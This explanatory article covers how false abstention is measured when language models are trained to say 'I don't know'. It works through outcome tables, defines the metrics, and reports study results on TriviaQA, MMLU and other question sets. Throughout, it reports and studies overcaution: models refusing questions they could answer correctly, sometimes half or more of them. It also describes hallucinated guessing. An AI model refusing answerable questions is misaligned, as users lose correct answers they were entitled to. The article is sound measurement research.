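# How often language models trained to say "I don't know" refuse questions they could have answered

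## What counts as a false abstention and how it is counted

A large language model picks up a good deal of factual knowledge as it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. When asked about something outside that knowledge, it often gives a plausible wrong answer, called a hallucination. One remedy is abstention training, which is further training that teaches the model to say "I don't know", or something equivalent, where it would otherwise guess. However, the trained model also abstains on some questions that it used to answer correctly, and each of those responses is a false abstention.

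Published rates of false abstention are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which questions a model could have answered and divide the count by different totals. They also use the word "refusal" for several things. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates three grounds for abstaining: the question has no proper answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would violate human values such as safety. False abstention concerns knowledge, so it doesn't include safety refusals, such as a chatbot declining to explain how to build a bomb.

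### Closed-book questions and guessing

Most of the measurements come from closed-book question answering, where the model must answer factual questions from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. Four question sets recur in the literature. TriviaQA contains questions and answers that quiz enthusiasts wrote. Natural Questions pairs queries that people typed into Google with answers from Wikipedia. PopQA contains template-made questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects from law to physics.

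Models guess partly because an answer usually follows a question in ordinary text, so an answer is the likely continuation whether or not the model has the fact. Later tuning can strengthen this habit, since a model trained on answers it had no way of knowing may learn to answer regardless. Grading also encourages guessing. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain accuracy gives an abstention the same value as a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

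This behavior persists in the leading models of late 2026, though its rate varies widely. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it did not give a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

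These numbers do not measure false abstention. The benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. The rate does not compare the model with an earlier version of itself. An abstention on a question the model could have answered counts in the denominator just as a justified one does, so it makes the rate lower and therefore better.

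### The basic recipe

Abstention training begins with a test of which questions the base model can answer. The base model is the model before abstention training, and it may well be a chat model that has already had other tuning. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and drew ten responses to each from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Responses to the same question can differ because sampling involves chance. The paper gives the example of a question about the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Three of the ten responses correctly name Gimli and seven are wrong, including one that names Thorin Oakenshield, a character from *The Hobbit*.

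A question counts as known if the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct meets the knowledge threshold. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at one in ten in the simplest of their methods, so the question about the dwarf Gimli counts as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses ten in ten for most of its work, which would make the same question unknown for the same model. The target response for a known question is then one of the model's own correct answers, and for an unknown question it is a stock sentence of apology or ignorance.

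Researchers train on these targets in several ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** adjusts the model's weights so that the target responses become more probable.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** takes two responses to the same question, a better and a worse one, and raises the probability of the better relative to the worse.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** lets the model write its own responses, scores them with a reward model, and moves the weights in small, limited steps towards responses that score well.
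- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** draws a group of responses to one question and strengthens those that score above the group's average.

The DPO data come from the same labels. For a known question, the preferred response is a correct answer and the rejected response is "I don't know". For an unknown question, the preferred response is "I don't know" and the rejected response is the model's wrong answer.

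### The nine outcomes

When a model abstains, researchers can't see the answer it would have given. An appendix to *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) explains that they can therefore use the trained model's responses alone to calculate how reliable its answers are, but not to tell how many questions it refused while knowing the answer.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by first asking the base model the same test questions. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, both before and after training, so each question has nine possible outcomes. The table below uses their numbering, N₁ to N₉, with counts from an invented example in which the base model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 600 right.

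| | Correct before | Wrong before | Abstained before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after** | N₁ = 480 | N₂ = 40 | N₃ = 0 |
| **Wrong after** | N₄ = 30 | N₅ = 140 | N₆ = 0 |
| **Abstained after** | N₇ = 90 | N₈ = 220 | N₉ = 0 |

The false abstentions sit in N₇. All the usual measures are ratios of these cells, with N for the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
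| False-abstention rate (over-conservativeness score) | N₇ / (N₁ + N₄ + N₇) | 90 / 600 = 15% |
| Prudence score | (N₈ + N₉) / (N₅ + N₆ + N₈ + N₉) | 220 / 360 = 61% |
| Honesty score | ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness) | ½ × (61% + 85%) = 73% |
| Change in accuracy | (N₂ + N₃ − N₄ − N₇) / N | −80 / 1,000 = −8 points |
| Answer rate | (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅ + N₆) / N | 690 / 1,000 = 69% |
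| Risk | (N₄ + N₅ + N₆) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅ + N₆) | 170 / 690 = 25% |
| Abstention precision | (N₈ + N₉) / (N₇ + N₈ + N₉) | 220 / 310 = 71% |

The denominator of the false-abstention rate is the number of questions the base model answered correctly. These include the 30 questions in N₄, which the trained model attempted but got wrong. Yang and colleagues deliberately exclude these losses from the numerator because any kind of training can make a model forget things.

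Prudence is measured on the questions the base model got wrong, excluding the 40 that the trained model now answers correctly, since abstaining on those would not have been prudent. That leaves 360 questions, and the trained model's 220 abstentions give a score of 61%. Without the exclusion, the score would be 55% of the 400 questions the base model missed. Because of the exclusion, a model can raise its prudence score without abstaining more often if it corrects some of its wrong answers.

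The honesty score averages the prudence score and 100% minus the over-conservativeness score, so its effective baseline is 50%. A model that never abstains scores 50% because its prudence and over-conservativeness scores are both 0. A model that always abstains also scores 50%, because both are 100%. So does a model that abstains at random, at any rate, if its answers are otherwise unchanged. The 73% in the example is therefore 23 points better than the score of a model that can't tell which questions it can answer. The average also hides the trade-off between the two rates. A model with a prudence score of 90% and an over-conservativeness score of 44% would also score 73%, but few users would consider it equivalent to the model in the example.

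Answer rate and risk can be calculated from the trained model's responses, without a base model. They should be reported together because a model can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions. In the example, the risk falls from 40% to 25% while the answer rate falls from 100% to 69%.

Abstention precision, which Zhang and colleagues call rejection precision, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the model would have got wrong before training. The figure of 71% is hard to interpret without knowing that random abstention would have scored 40%, the base model's error rate. A stronger base model lowers precision even if the trained model is no worse at judging when to abstain. Suppose the base model had 900 questions right, and the trained model again refused 15% of those and 55% of the other 100. It would then abstain falsely 135 times and justifiably 55 times, so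 its precision would be 29%, although its false-abstention rate would still be 15%.

A reader can convert one measure into the other, given the base model's accuracy:

false-abstention rate = (1 − abstention precision) × (1 − answer rate) / base accuracy

With the example's numbers, the false-abstention rate is 0.29 × 0.31 / 0.60, or 15%. Readers can calculate this rate for any study that reports those quantities, even if the study never uses the term.

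The same table shows how a hallucination rate like AA-Omniscience's can reward false abstention. The trained model gives 170 wrong answers among 480 responses that are not correct, a rate of 35%. If it had correctly answered the 90 questions it wrongly refused, there would be 170 wrong answers among 390 responses that are not correct, and the rate would rise to 44%. That is a worse score, even though the model would have given more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

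A base model may already abstain on some questions, which puts them in the right-hand column. These questions never enter the denominator of the false-abstention rate, and if the trained model also abstains on them, this raises its prudence score. An overly cautious base model can therefore make the trained model look prudent.

The other complication is grading. Yang and colleagues detect abstentions by looking for phrases such as "I'm not familiar with", and mark answers by searching the response for the reference answer, with ChatGPT as a further check. Cheng and colleagues also search for the reference answer, and cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA. Each misgraded base answer moves a question into or out of the 600, so small differences between two false-abstention rates may come from grading errors.

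### What a fall in accuracy hides

Many studies report only accuracy before and after training. As the formula shows, the drop in accuracy counts false abstentions (N₇) together with newly wrong answers (N₄) and subtracts newly right answers (N₂ and N₃), so it does not measure false abstentions on their own.

In the example, accuracy falls from 60% to 52%. This drop of eight percentage points is smaller than the 15% false abstention rate for two reasons. The 90 false abstentions make up 9% of all questions but 15% of those the base model could answer, and the 40 newly right answers offset part of the loss. If the trained model had gained 120 right answers instead of 40, accuracy would have stayed at 60% despite the same 90 false abstentions. Models do gain right answers this way, and Yang and colleagues suggest that training may draw out answers the model already had or add some new knowledge.

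The drop in accuracy can also overstate false abstention. Suppose that of the 600 questions the model still answers 480 correctly, gets 90 wrong and refuses 30, and gains no correct answers elsewhere. Accuracy drops by 12 points, but the false-abstention rate is only 5%. In an extreme case from *Alignment for Honesty*, a comparison model tuned on TriviaQA answers with no "I don't know" targets fell from 100% to 87.7% accuracy on a set of familiar questions without a single false abstention.

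Hedged responses complicate the count further. A response that expresses ignorance but contains the right answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be Gimli", counts as correct in the accuracy that Yang and colleagues report and as an abstention in the table of outcomes. If 20 of the 90 false abstentions took that form, reported accuracy would be 54% instead of 52%, and the false-abstention rate would remain 15%.

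Overall totals are not enough to determine the false-abstention rate. Suppose a paper gives only the totals from the example, with 600 right answers before training and 520 right answers, 170 wrong answers and 310 abstentions after. If all 310 abstentions fell on questions the base model had wrong, the rate is zero. If they all fell on questions it had right, the rate is 52%. The totals are consistent with either rate and with any in between. The rate can be determined only from a question-by-question comparison, or from a figure that depends on one, such as abstention precision.

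This comparison shows that the base model answered a question correctly, but not that the trained model still could. In the example, the trained model attempts 510 of the 600 questions the base model got right and answers 30 of them incorrectly. Training has clearly disturbed some answers, so a few of the 90 refusals may have prevented an error. The 15% still measures the share of correct answers that users lost to refusals, but it may slightly overstate how often the trained model misjudges what it now knows.

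### Three meanings of "answerable"

So far a question has counted as answerable if the base model got it right in one attempt, which is the usual test. Yang and colleagues run it at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word and so gives one fixed response per question. The test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The problem is worst on multiple-choice exams. A model that knew the answers to half of MMLU and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would get 62.5% right, and a fifth of its right answers would be luck. If abstention training then worked perfectly, so that the model answered what it knew and declined everything else, its measured false-abstention rate would be 20%.

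A stricter definition counts a question as answerable only if the base model gets it right in most or all of several samples. The training recipe labels questions in the same way. This standard excludes most lucky guesses. It also excludes the questions the base model answers inconsistently, which the trained model is most likely to refuse, so the measured loss is smaller. Suppose that, of the 600 questions in the example, the base model gets 450 right in all ten samples and the other 150 right in only some. If 20 of the 90 refusals come from the first group and 70 from the second, the strict false-abstention rate is 20 out of 450, or about 4%.

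The two meanings can conflict within a single study. If the threshold is ten correct answers out of ten, a question the base model gets right nine times receives "I don't know" as its training target. A model that learns this target perfectly will abstain, and a test based on one attempt will most likely count that as a false abstention. The threshold also affects how often the trained model abstains, which researchers have to measure separately by experiment.

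In the third sense, a question is answerable if it has an answer, regardless of who knows it. Wen and colleagues treat this as a property of the query, separate from the model's confidence. A query may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, lacks necessary context, or asks for something no human or machine could know. A test set built by Yang and colleagues shows how this sense differs from the other two. It contains 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, chosen so that the model could have no knowledge of them. A question about who wrote one of these papers is answerable in the third sense, because every paper has authors, but the model cannot know the answer, so "I don't know" is the best response available.

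If all 1,000 questions in the invented example have answers, as trivia questions generally do, then all 310 abstentions are false under the third meaning.

| Meaning of "answerable" | Answerable questions | False abstentions | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model got it right in all ten samples | 450 | 20 | 4% |
| The base model got it right in one attempt | 600 | 90 | 15% |
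| The question has an answer | 1,000 | 310 | 31% |

The model and its responses are the same in every row. Abstention precision varies even more, from 94% in the first row to 71% in the second and zero in the third.

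## Supervised tuning measured question by question

Yang and colleagues ran their before-and-after comparison mainly on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat.

The 8,000 training questions are not a random sample of TriviaQA. At temperature 0, the base model got about half of them right, compared with 74% of the test questions, so the training set has almost twice the test set's proportion of failures. The researchers chose this balance to keep the trained model from refusing too often or too rarely, and a different balance might have produced different rates.

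The prompt matters as well, because the base model received only the question, while the trained models also received an instruction that it was appropriate to apologize and decline if they did not know the answer. To isolate the instruction's effect, the researchers also gave it to the base model.

### Four ways to write the training targets

The four training methods differ mainly in how they treat questions that the model gets right in only some of its ten samples, such as the one about Gimli.

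| Method | Target when 3 of 10 responses are correct | Target when none is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | One of the correct answers | An apology for being unable to answer |
| Confidence-Num | A correct answer after "I'm only about 30% confident" | An apology |
| Confidence-Verb | A correct answer after a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this" | An apology |
| Multisample | Three training examples with a correct answer, seven with an apology | Ten training examples with an apology |

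Absolute uses a knowledge threshold of one in ten, so only questions with no correct responses get the apology. About a quarter of the training questions fell into that group. When Yang and colleagues raised the threshold, prudence and false abstentions both rose. Cheng and colleagues used the highest possible threshold, ten in ten.

The two Confidence methods keep Absolute's labels and add a statement of confidence based on the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. The model can then express doubt without refusing, because a response that gives an answer after "I'm really not sure about this, but" still counts as an answer.

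Multisample makes each sampled response a separate training example, for 80,000 in total, and replaces each wrong response with an apology. The model thus learns how often to apologize for a given question. At temperature 0, however, it gives only its most probable response, so a model that had learned the proportions well would refuse the Gimli question, since seven of its ten targets are apologies. In practice, Multisample's threshold is therefore closer to a half than to a tenth, and it should refuse more often than Absolute.

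### Results on TriviaQA

The TriviaQA test set has 9,960 questions. The base model answered 73.71% of them correctly, or about 7,340, and never abstained.

| Method | False-abstention rate | Prudence score | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| Instruction only, no training | 12.50 | 33.77 | 60.64 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 9.94 | 47.70 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
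| Confidence-Num | 12.38 | 61.11 | 74.37 | 69.80 |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.68 | 58.91 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 15.89 | 67.72 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

The instruction alone made the model refuse one in eight of the questions it had answered correctly, and its prudence score was only 34%. The model trained with Confidence-Num had practically the same false-abstention rate but a prudence score of 61%. Training therefore improved the choice of which questions to refuse and did not just make the model refuse more often.

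The trained models also had the instruction in their prompt, so each rate in the table reflects both the instruction and the training. Compared with the untrained model given the same instruction, Absolute and Confidence-Verb reduced false abstention, Confidence-Num barely changed it, and only Multisample increased it. The difference between Absolute and Confidence-Verb is too small to rank them. Each rate is based on about 7,340 questions and has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points from question sampling alone.

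A rate of zero does not by itself show that training succeeded. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison model on data that contained no apologies. It never abstained on TriviaQA, but its accuracy still fell by 2.2 points.

Multisample has the best honesty score, but this depends on how the score weighs errors. The score gives equal weight to the rate of false refusals among the roughly 7,340 questions the base model got right and the rate of justified refusals among the roughly 2,620 it got wrong. One justified refusal therefore raises the score as much as 2.8 false refusals lower it. Compared with Confidence-Verb, Multisample falsely refuses about 380 more questions and justifiably refuses about 230 more, if we ignore the base model's errors that either model now corrects. Someone who considers losing a correct answer as bad as getting a wrong one would choose Confidence-Verb.

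*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a different measure, the Refusal Index, which uses the correlation between a model's refusals and the errors in its answers. The index is meant to compare models independently of how often they refuse.

### Why accuracy fell by less than the refusals

The base model answered 73.71% of the test questions correctly. After Multisample training, the model refused 15.89% of those (the false-abstention rate), or 11.7% of all test questions. Yet accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. The gap between these last two figures is very different for the other methods.

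| Method | False abstentions, as % of all questions | Fall in accuracy, in points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Confidence-Num | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Confidence-Verb | 7.9 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Multisample | 11.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

For Multisample, the gap is about 690 questions. Newly right answers and refusals that contain the right answer anyway must together outnumber newly wrong answers by that many. Yang and colleagues count such refusals towards accuracy as "loosely correct". The published totals do not include separate figures for the three groups.

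A second test set, PKQA, gives a better idea of how much the loosely correct responses matter. It contains 1,000 questions that the base model can almost certainly answer, because the model generated them. The researchers prompted it for simple factual questions with short answers on 22 topics, from animals to transportation. They then removed near-duplicates and used ChatGPT to discard questions the model answered incorrectly. The base model's accuracy on PKQA is therefore 100%, so training can't add any correct answers.

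After Multisample training, the model abstained on 94 of these questions, but its accuracy was 96.2%, with only 38 responses lacking the correct answer. Even if all 38 were abstentions, at least 56 of the 94 false abstentions, or about 60%, still gave the user the answer. Refusals therefore withheld the answer on at most 3.8% of the questions, compared with a reported false-abstention rate of 9.4%.

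If 60% of Multisample's refusals on familiar TriviaQA questions also contained the answer, those roughly 700 questions would be enough to account for the gap, even if the model got no new questions right. The true share is probably lower, because the model likely knows those answers less securely than the answers to questions it wrote itself. Still, the PKQA result makes it risky to read 15.89% as the share of correct answers that users lost.

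The way the researchers detect abstentions adds to the uncertainty. Their program searches for phrases such as "I apologize", "not aware of", "not familiar with" and "I'm not able to". It also searches for "however, I must point out", which could easily appear in a correct answer that disputes a detail of the question. The list does not include "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", so the program would treat "I'm not sure, but it may be Gimli" as an ordinary answer and a bare "I don't know" as a wrong one. Counting abstentions as wrong answers probably matters little for the trained models, which learned a stock apology that the program recognizes. It could matter more for the untrained model, which may decline in different words.

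### Familiar, obscure and multiple-choice questions

The methods rank differently on PKQA. The instruction alone caused false abstentions on 1.5% of questions, Confidence-Verb on 3.6%, Confidence-Num on 5.1%, Absolute on 8.0% and Multisample on 9.4%. Absolute had the lowest rate on TriviaQA but the second highest on PKQA.

PUQA, the counterpart to PKQA, consists of questions about scientific papers from 2023. After training with Absolute, the model abstained on 34% of them, hardly more than the 29% it reached with the instruction alone. It abstained on 80% after Confidence-Verb, 86% after Multisample and 87% after Confidence-Num. The Absolute model refused almost as many easy questions as the Multisample model but far fewer impossible ones, which suggests that Absolute taught it relatively little about the limits of its knowledge.

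PUQA is a narrow test, though. Every question has the form "Who wrote the paper" followed by a title, and the set includes no famous papers whose authors the model might know. A model that had learned to refuse every question about who wrote a paper would score 100%.

Non-AmbigQA is more like ordinary use. It contains 5,325 questions from Natural Questions that each have a single clear answer. None of these questions were in the training data, and the base model got 49.63% of them right. Yang and colleagues found false-abstention rates of 5.03% with the instruction alone, 9.80% for Absolute, 12.22% for Confidence-Num, 13.62% for Confidence-Verb and 24.37% for Multisample.

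Multisample thus refused one in four of the questions that the base model could answer, 1.5 times its rate on TriviaQA. As a share of all questions, however, these refusals were nearly as frequent on TriviaQA, at 11.7% compared with 12.1% here. The rate is higher here because the base model knew fewer of the answers, so a similar number of refusals per hundred questions made up a larger share of those it could answer. Prudence was slightly lower than on TriviaQA, at 64.73%.

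The highest false-abstention rate in the study comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Models trained only on 8,000 TriviaQA questions rarely abstained on it. Multisample had a false-abstention rate of 4.15% and a prudence score of 9.53%. After the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the training data and retrained the models, Multisample's false-abstention rate rose to 44.61% and its prudence score to 78.95%. Its accuracy was 33.73%, compared with 47.17% for the base model. The same 284 questions raised Confidence-Verb's false-abstention rate only from 1.03% to 5.30%, and its prudence score only to 14.64%.

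Lucky guesses may account for much of the 44.61%. If the base model guessed blindly whenever it lacked the answer, luck would supply 17.6 of its 47.17 points of accuracy, and a model trained to abstain only when it lacked the answer would still have a false-abstention rate of 37% on this test. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, because of lucky guesses, a rate of 45% on a multiple-choice exam isn't three times as bad as a rate of 15% on open questions.

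To find out whether the caution spread beyond factual questions, Yang and colleagues gave the models 1,320 requests for things like summaries, emails and code. GPT-4 rated the responses 8.62 out of 10 for the base model, 8.61 for Confidence-Verb and 8.56 for Multisample. This is reassuring, but the researchers left the instruction about declining out of these prompts, so the test reveals little about how the models behave when a prompt includes such an instruction.

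### Other sizes and model families

The researchers repeated the TriviaQA test with Confidence-Verb on two other sizes of Llama 2 Chat and on three Chinese chat models of the same period.

| Base model | Base accuracy | False-abstention rate, instruction only | False-abstention rate, Confidence-Verb | Prudence, Confidence-Verb | Accuracy, Confidence-Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 69.07 | 36.63 | 11.43 | 56.04 | 68.12 |
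| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 73.71 | 12.50 | 10.68 | 58.91 | 73.34 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 84.55 | 4.93 | 6.51 | 51.44 | 83.10 |
| InternLM Chat 7B | 41.93 | 23.42 | 15.35 | 56.98 | 38.24 |
| Qwen Chat 7B | 44.43 | 0 | 14.08 | 51.13 | 49.60 |
| Baichuan2 Chat 7B | 58.86 | 4.86 | 15.80 | 64.53 | 51.24 |

After training, the rates lie between 6.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than with the instruction alone. The three Llama models, which answered the most questions correctly before training, have the three lowest rates. This may be because a model that can answer more questions also gives more of its correct answers reliably, so it has fewer borderline questions to refuse. Six models are too few to establish the pattern as a general rule.

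The 70B model answers more freely, which reduces both warranted and unnecessary refusals. Its prudence score is the lowest of the three Llama models, and its honesty score, 71.27%, is below the 13B model's 74.12%, so its low rate of unnecessary refusals doesn't prove that it judges its own knowledge better.

Accuracy is a poor guide to false abstention. After training, Qwen refused 14.08% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, or 6.3% of all questions, yet its accuracy rose by 5.2 points because newly right answers and loosely correct refusals more than made up for the losses. Baichuan2 had a similar false-abstention rate of 15.80%, but its accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

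With the instruction alone, Qwen has a false-abstention rate of zero, but it lost nearly all of its right answers and its accuracy is 1.46%. Yang and colleagues explain that the model could not return valid replies to the prompt. Its replies contained none of the phrases on the list, so they were not counted as abstentions.

### One answer as evidence of knowledge

The test accepts one correct response as knowledge, so it can conflict with Multisample's training targets. If the base model's most probable answer to a question is right but only four of its ten sampled answers are, six of the ten targets will be apologies. If the trained model then apologises, the test will count a false abstention. Some part of the 15.89% must come from such questions, and that part reflects the researchers' choice of targets more than the model's errors.

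Checking only one answer per question can also miss things the model knows. Yang and colleagues note that rewording a question can be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the model failed a question in one wording but would have passed it in another, abstaining on that question counts as prudent, which makes the measured loss too small.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) instead looks for evidence of knowledge in the text a model was trained on. Its benchmark counts a refusal of an answerable question as a false negative. But training data can't settle what a model knows either, because, as Yang and colleagues argue, a model does not memorize all of it and may fail to use what it did memorize. They therefore prefer to ask whether a model can answer a question correctly, and leave open whether it "knows" the answer in some deeper sense.

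### The same score on newer models

In *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) reported the over-conservativeness score for three models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They trained each on 2,000 labelled questions from PopQA, SQuAD or Non-AmbigQA. SQuAD normally comes with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers removed them so that the models had to rely on memory.

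They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO applied after supervised fine-tuning, and their own method, WHAT. In WHAT, a small network learns to rank candidate responses using the model's internal state. A correct answer ranks highest, followed by a justified expression of uncertainty, an unjustified one and a wrong answer. The ranking helps select target responses for thousands of further questions that have no reference answers, and the model then undergoes supervised training on those responses. The table gives each false-abstention rate with the prudence score in brackets. The WHAT results are for the version that ranks whole lists of responses at once.

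| Model | Question set | Supervised | DPO | WHAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PopQA | 13.01 (47.63) | 11.35 (49.31) | 15.25 (60.23) |
| | SQuAD | 13.47 (29.09) | 15.88 (34.70) | 9.10 (33.78) |
| | Non-AmbigQA | 13.21 (32.15) | 11.52 (29.10) | 13.91 (39.69) |
| Gemma 2 9B | PopQA | 19.94 (65.32) | 23.29 (67.23) | 10.95 (69.31) |
| | SQuAD | 14.58 (38.10) | 15.57 (39.81) | 10.31 (46.09) |
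| | Non-AmbigQA | 10.37 (35.81) | 5.14 (34.92) | 10.68 (45.10) |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 11.69 (56.31) | 9.08 (55.32) | 12.57 (69.19) |
| | SQuAD | 10.29 (30.03) | 14.71 (36.75) | 9.15 (39.19) |
| | Non-AmbigQA | 14.33 (32.11) | 18.08 (36.70) | 14.37 (41.99) |

The supervised rates, from 10% to 20%, look similar to those for Llama 2, so there is no sign here that a newer base model solves the problem. On Non-AmbigQA, which both studies used, Xie and colleagues found false-abstention rates of 10% to 14% with prudence scores of 32% to 36%. Absolute, the closest of the earlier methods, had a false-abstention rate of 10% and a prudence score of 31% on that set.

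DPO did not consistently reduce false abstention. Its false-abstention rate was lower than that of supervised training in four of the nine comparisons and higher in five, with an average of 13.8%, compared with 13.4% for supervised training. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the Non-AmbigQA test had only 533 questions. WHAT did better, with an average rate of 11.8% and an average prudence score of 49%, compared with 41% for supervised training. It was also trained on many more questions, so its advantage may not come from the ranking alone.

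Two differences in method make it hard to compare these results closely with the Llama 2 results. Xie and colleagues treat a question as known if more than a tenth of the model's sampled responses are correct. This includes many questions that the model usually gets wrong, and refusing one of these would normally have counted as prudent in the earlier study. They also count a response as expressing uncertainty even if it gives an answer. One of the examples in their prompts names a composer and adds "But I am not sure", so the user still gets the answer. This may be why accuracy changed so little. After supervised training it was at most 4.5 points lower than with a cautious prompt alone, and on PopQA it was slightly higher.

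The researchers list over-conservativeness as a weakness of their method. They suspect that their test of a model's knowledge is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that fine-tuning may make a model forget some of what it learned about its own uncertainty in its original training.

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) train small added modules to produce a confidence score before the model answers, rather than training the model to refuse. They freeze the model's own weights, citing the accuracy losses from full fine-tuning. They evaluate the score by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher confidence than one it gets wrong; chance is 50%. With 1,000 labelled questions, their method averaged 84% across five question sets for Qwen2.5 7B. The best method without training, which compares 20 sampled responses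 for consistency, reached 74%.

Such a system has a false-abstention rate only once someone sets a minimum confidence for answering. Ni and colleagues choose cut-offs for one test, but they report only how often the resulting verdict matches whether the answer was correct. That figure combines false abstentions with missed errors, so it cannot be compared with the over-conservativeness scores.

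## Supervised and preference training compared on one dataset

Xie and colleagues found that DPO did not consistently reduce false abstention compared with supervised training, but an earlier experiment had a more favorable result. Cheng and colleagues labelled one set of questions as known or unknown to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, then trained the model on those labels in several ways. The model abstained on 43% of the questions it knew after supervised training and on about 22% after DPO.

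The questions came from TriviaQA, with 78,899 for training, 8,763 for choosing among saved versions of each model and 11,313 for testing. The researchers sampled ten answers from the model to each question at temperature 1 and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. Of the test questions, 45.05%, or about 5,097, were known. The target response to every unknown question was the same sentence, saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

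### Five ways of training on the same labels

The researchers trained the supervised version on the target responses for the whole training set. They made ten passes over the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation questions.

DPO took two stages. The researchers first gave the model supervised training on half the data, as a warm-up, so that it would already know the stock sentence. They then sampled several responses from the warmed-up model to each question in the other half and paired them in the usual way, with the stock sentence as the "I don't know" response. The model made one pass over these pairs, with the following loss to minimize:

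loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]) + α × supervised loss on y₊

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, π(y) is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and π₀(y) is its probability under the warmed-up model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference inside the brackets. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

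The last term is an addition to standard DPO, which constrains only the difference in likelihood between the two responses, so a model can satisfy it while making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. With the ten-in-ten labels, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the stock sentence that the grading program searches for. Adding a small supervised loss (α = 0.01) largely solved the problem.

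Adding this corrective term raised DPO's truthful rate from 66.14% to 77.89%. The truthful rate, Cheng and colleagues' main measure, is the share of all test questions that the model either answers correctly or justifiably declines. Larger values of α gave rates of 75.55% to 76.68%. With a knowledge threshold of five in ten, where the model had no trouble with the wording, the same term lowered the rate from 74.28% to 72.39%.

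Best-of-10 sampling starts from the same kind of warm-up and pairs, and uses the pairs to train a reward model to score the preferred response above the rejected one. At test time, the warmed-up model writes ten responses to each question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other versions give only their most probable response.

PPO uses that reward model during training instead. It starts from the warmed-up model and takes its questions from the second half of the data.

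The fifth method, hindsight instruction relabelling, is supervised training without pairs, although the paper groups it with the preference methods. The researchers labelled the questions at ten thresholds, from one in ten to ten in ten, and put an instruction before each question stating a "knowledge expression confidence level". This level was 0.1 for the strictest labels and 1.0 for the loosest. They also added examples at level 0, all of which were refusals. Changing the level in the prompt then makes the model more or less cautious without retraining.

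These versions differ in more than their training objectives. The learning rate for supervised training was 200 times the rate for DPO's second stage, and the preference-trained versions used only half the supervised examples. The main results do not include the model after its supervised warm-up but before DPO, so it is hard to tell how much of DPO's advantage came from the preference comparisons and how much from less supervised training.

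### Correct answers before and after training

In a chart in the paper, the untrained model answers 6,827 of the 11,313 test questions correctly, or 60%. *Rejection Improves Reliability* reports a similar figure, 58.9%, for the same model with no system prompt on TriviaQA's development set, which also has 11,313 questions. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test questions, and the last is each version's fall in correct answers as a percentage of the original 6,827.

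| Version | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Truthful rate | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 38 |
| Supervised | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 53 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 35 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 36 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 41 |
| Relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 55 |

Supervised training lowered the model's accuracy from about 60%, measured with one answer per question, to 28.57%, so the model lost more than half of its correct answers. Some later work gives the starting accuracy as 45.05%, but that is the share of questions the model got right ten times out of ten.

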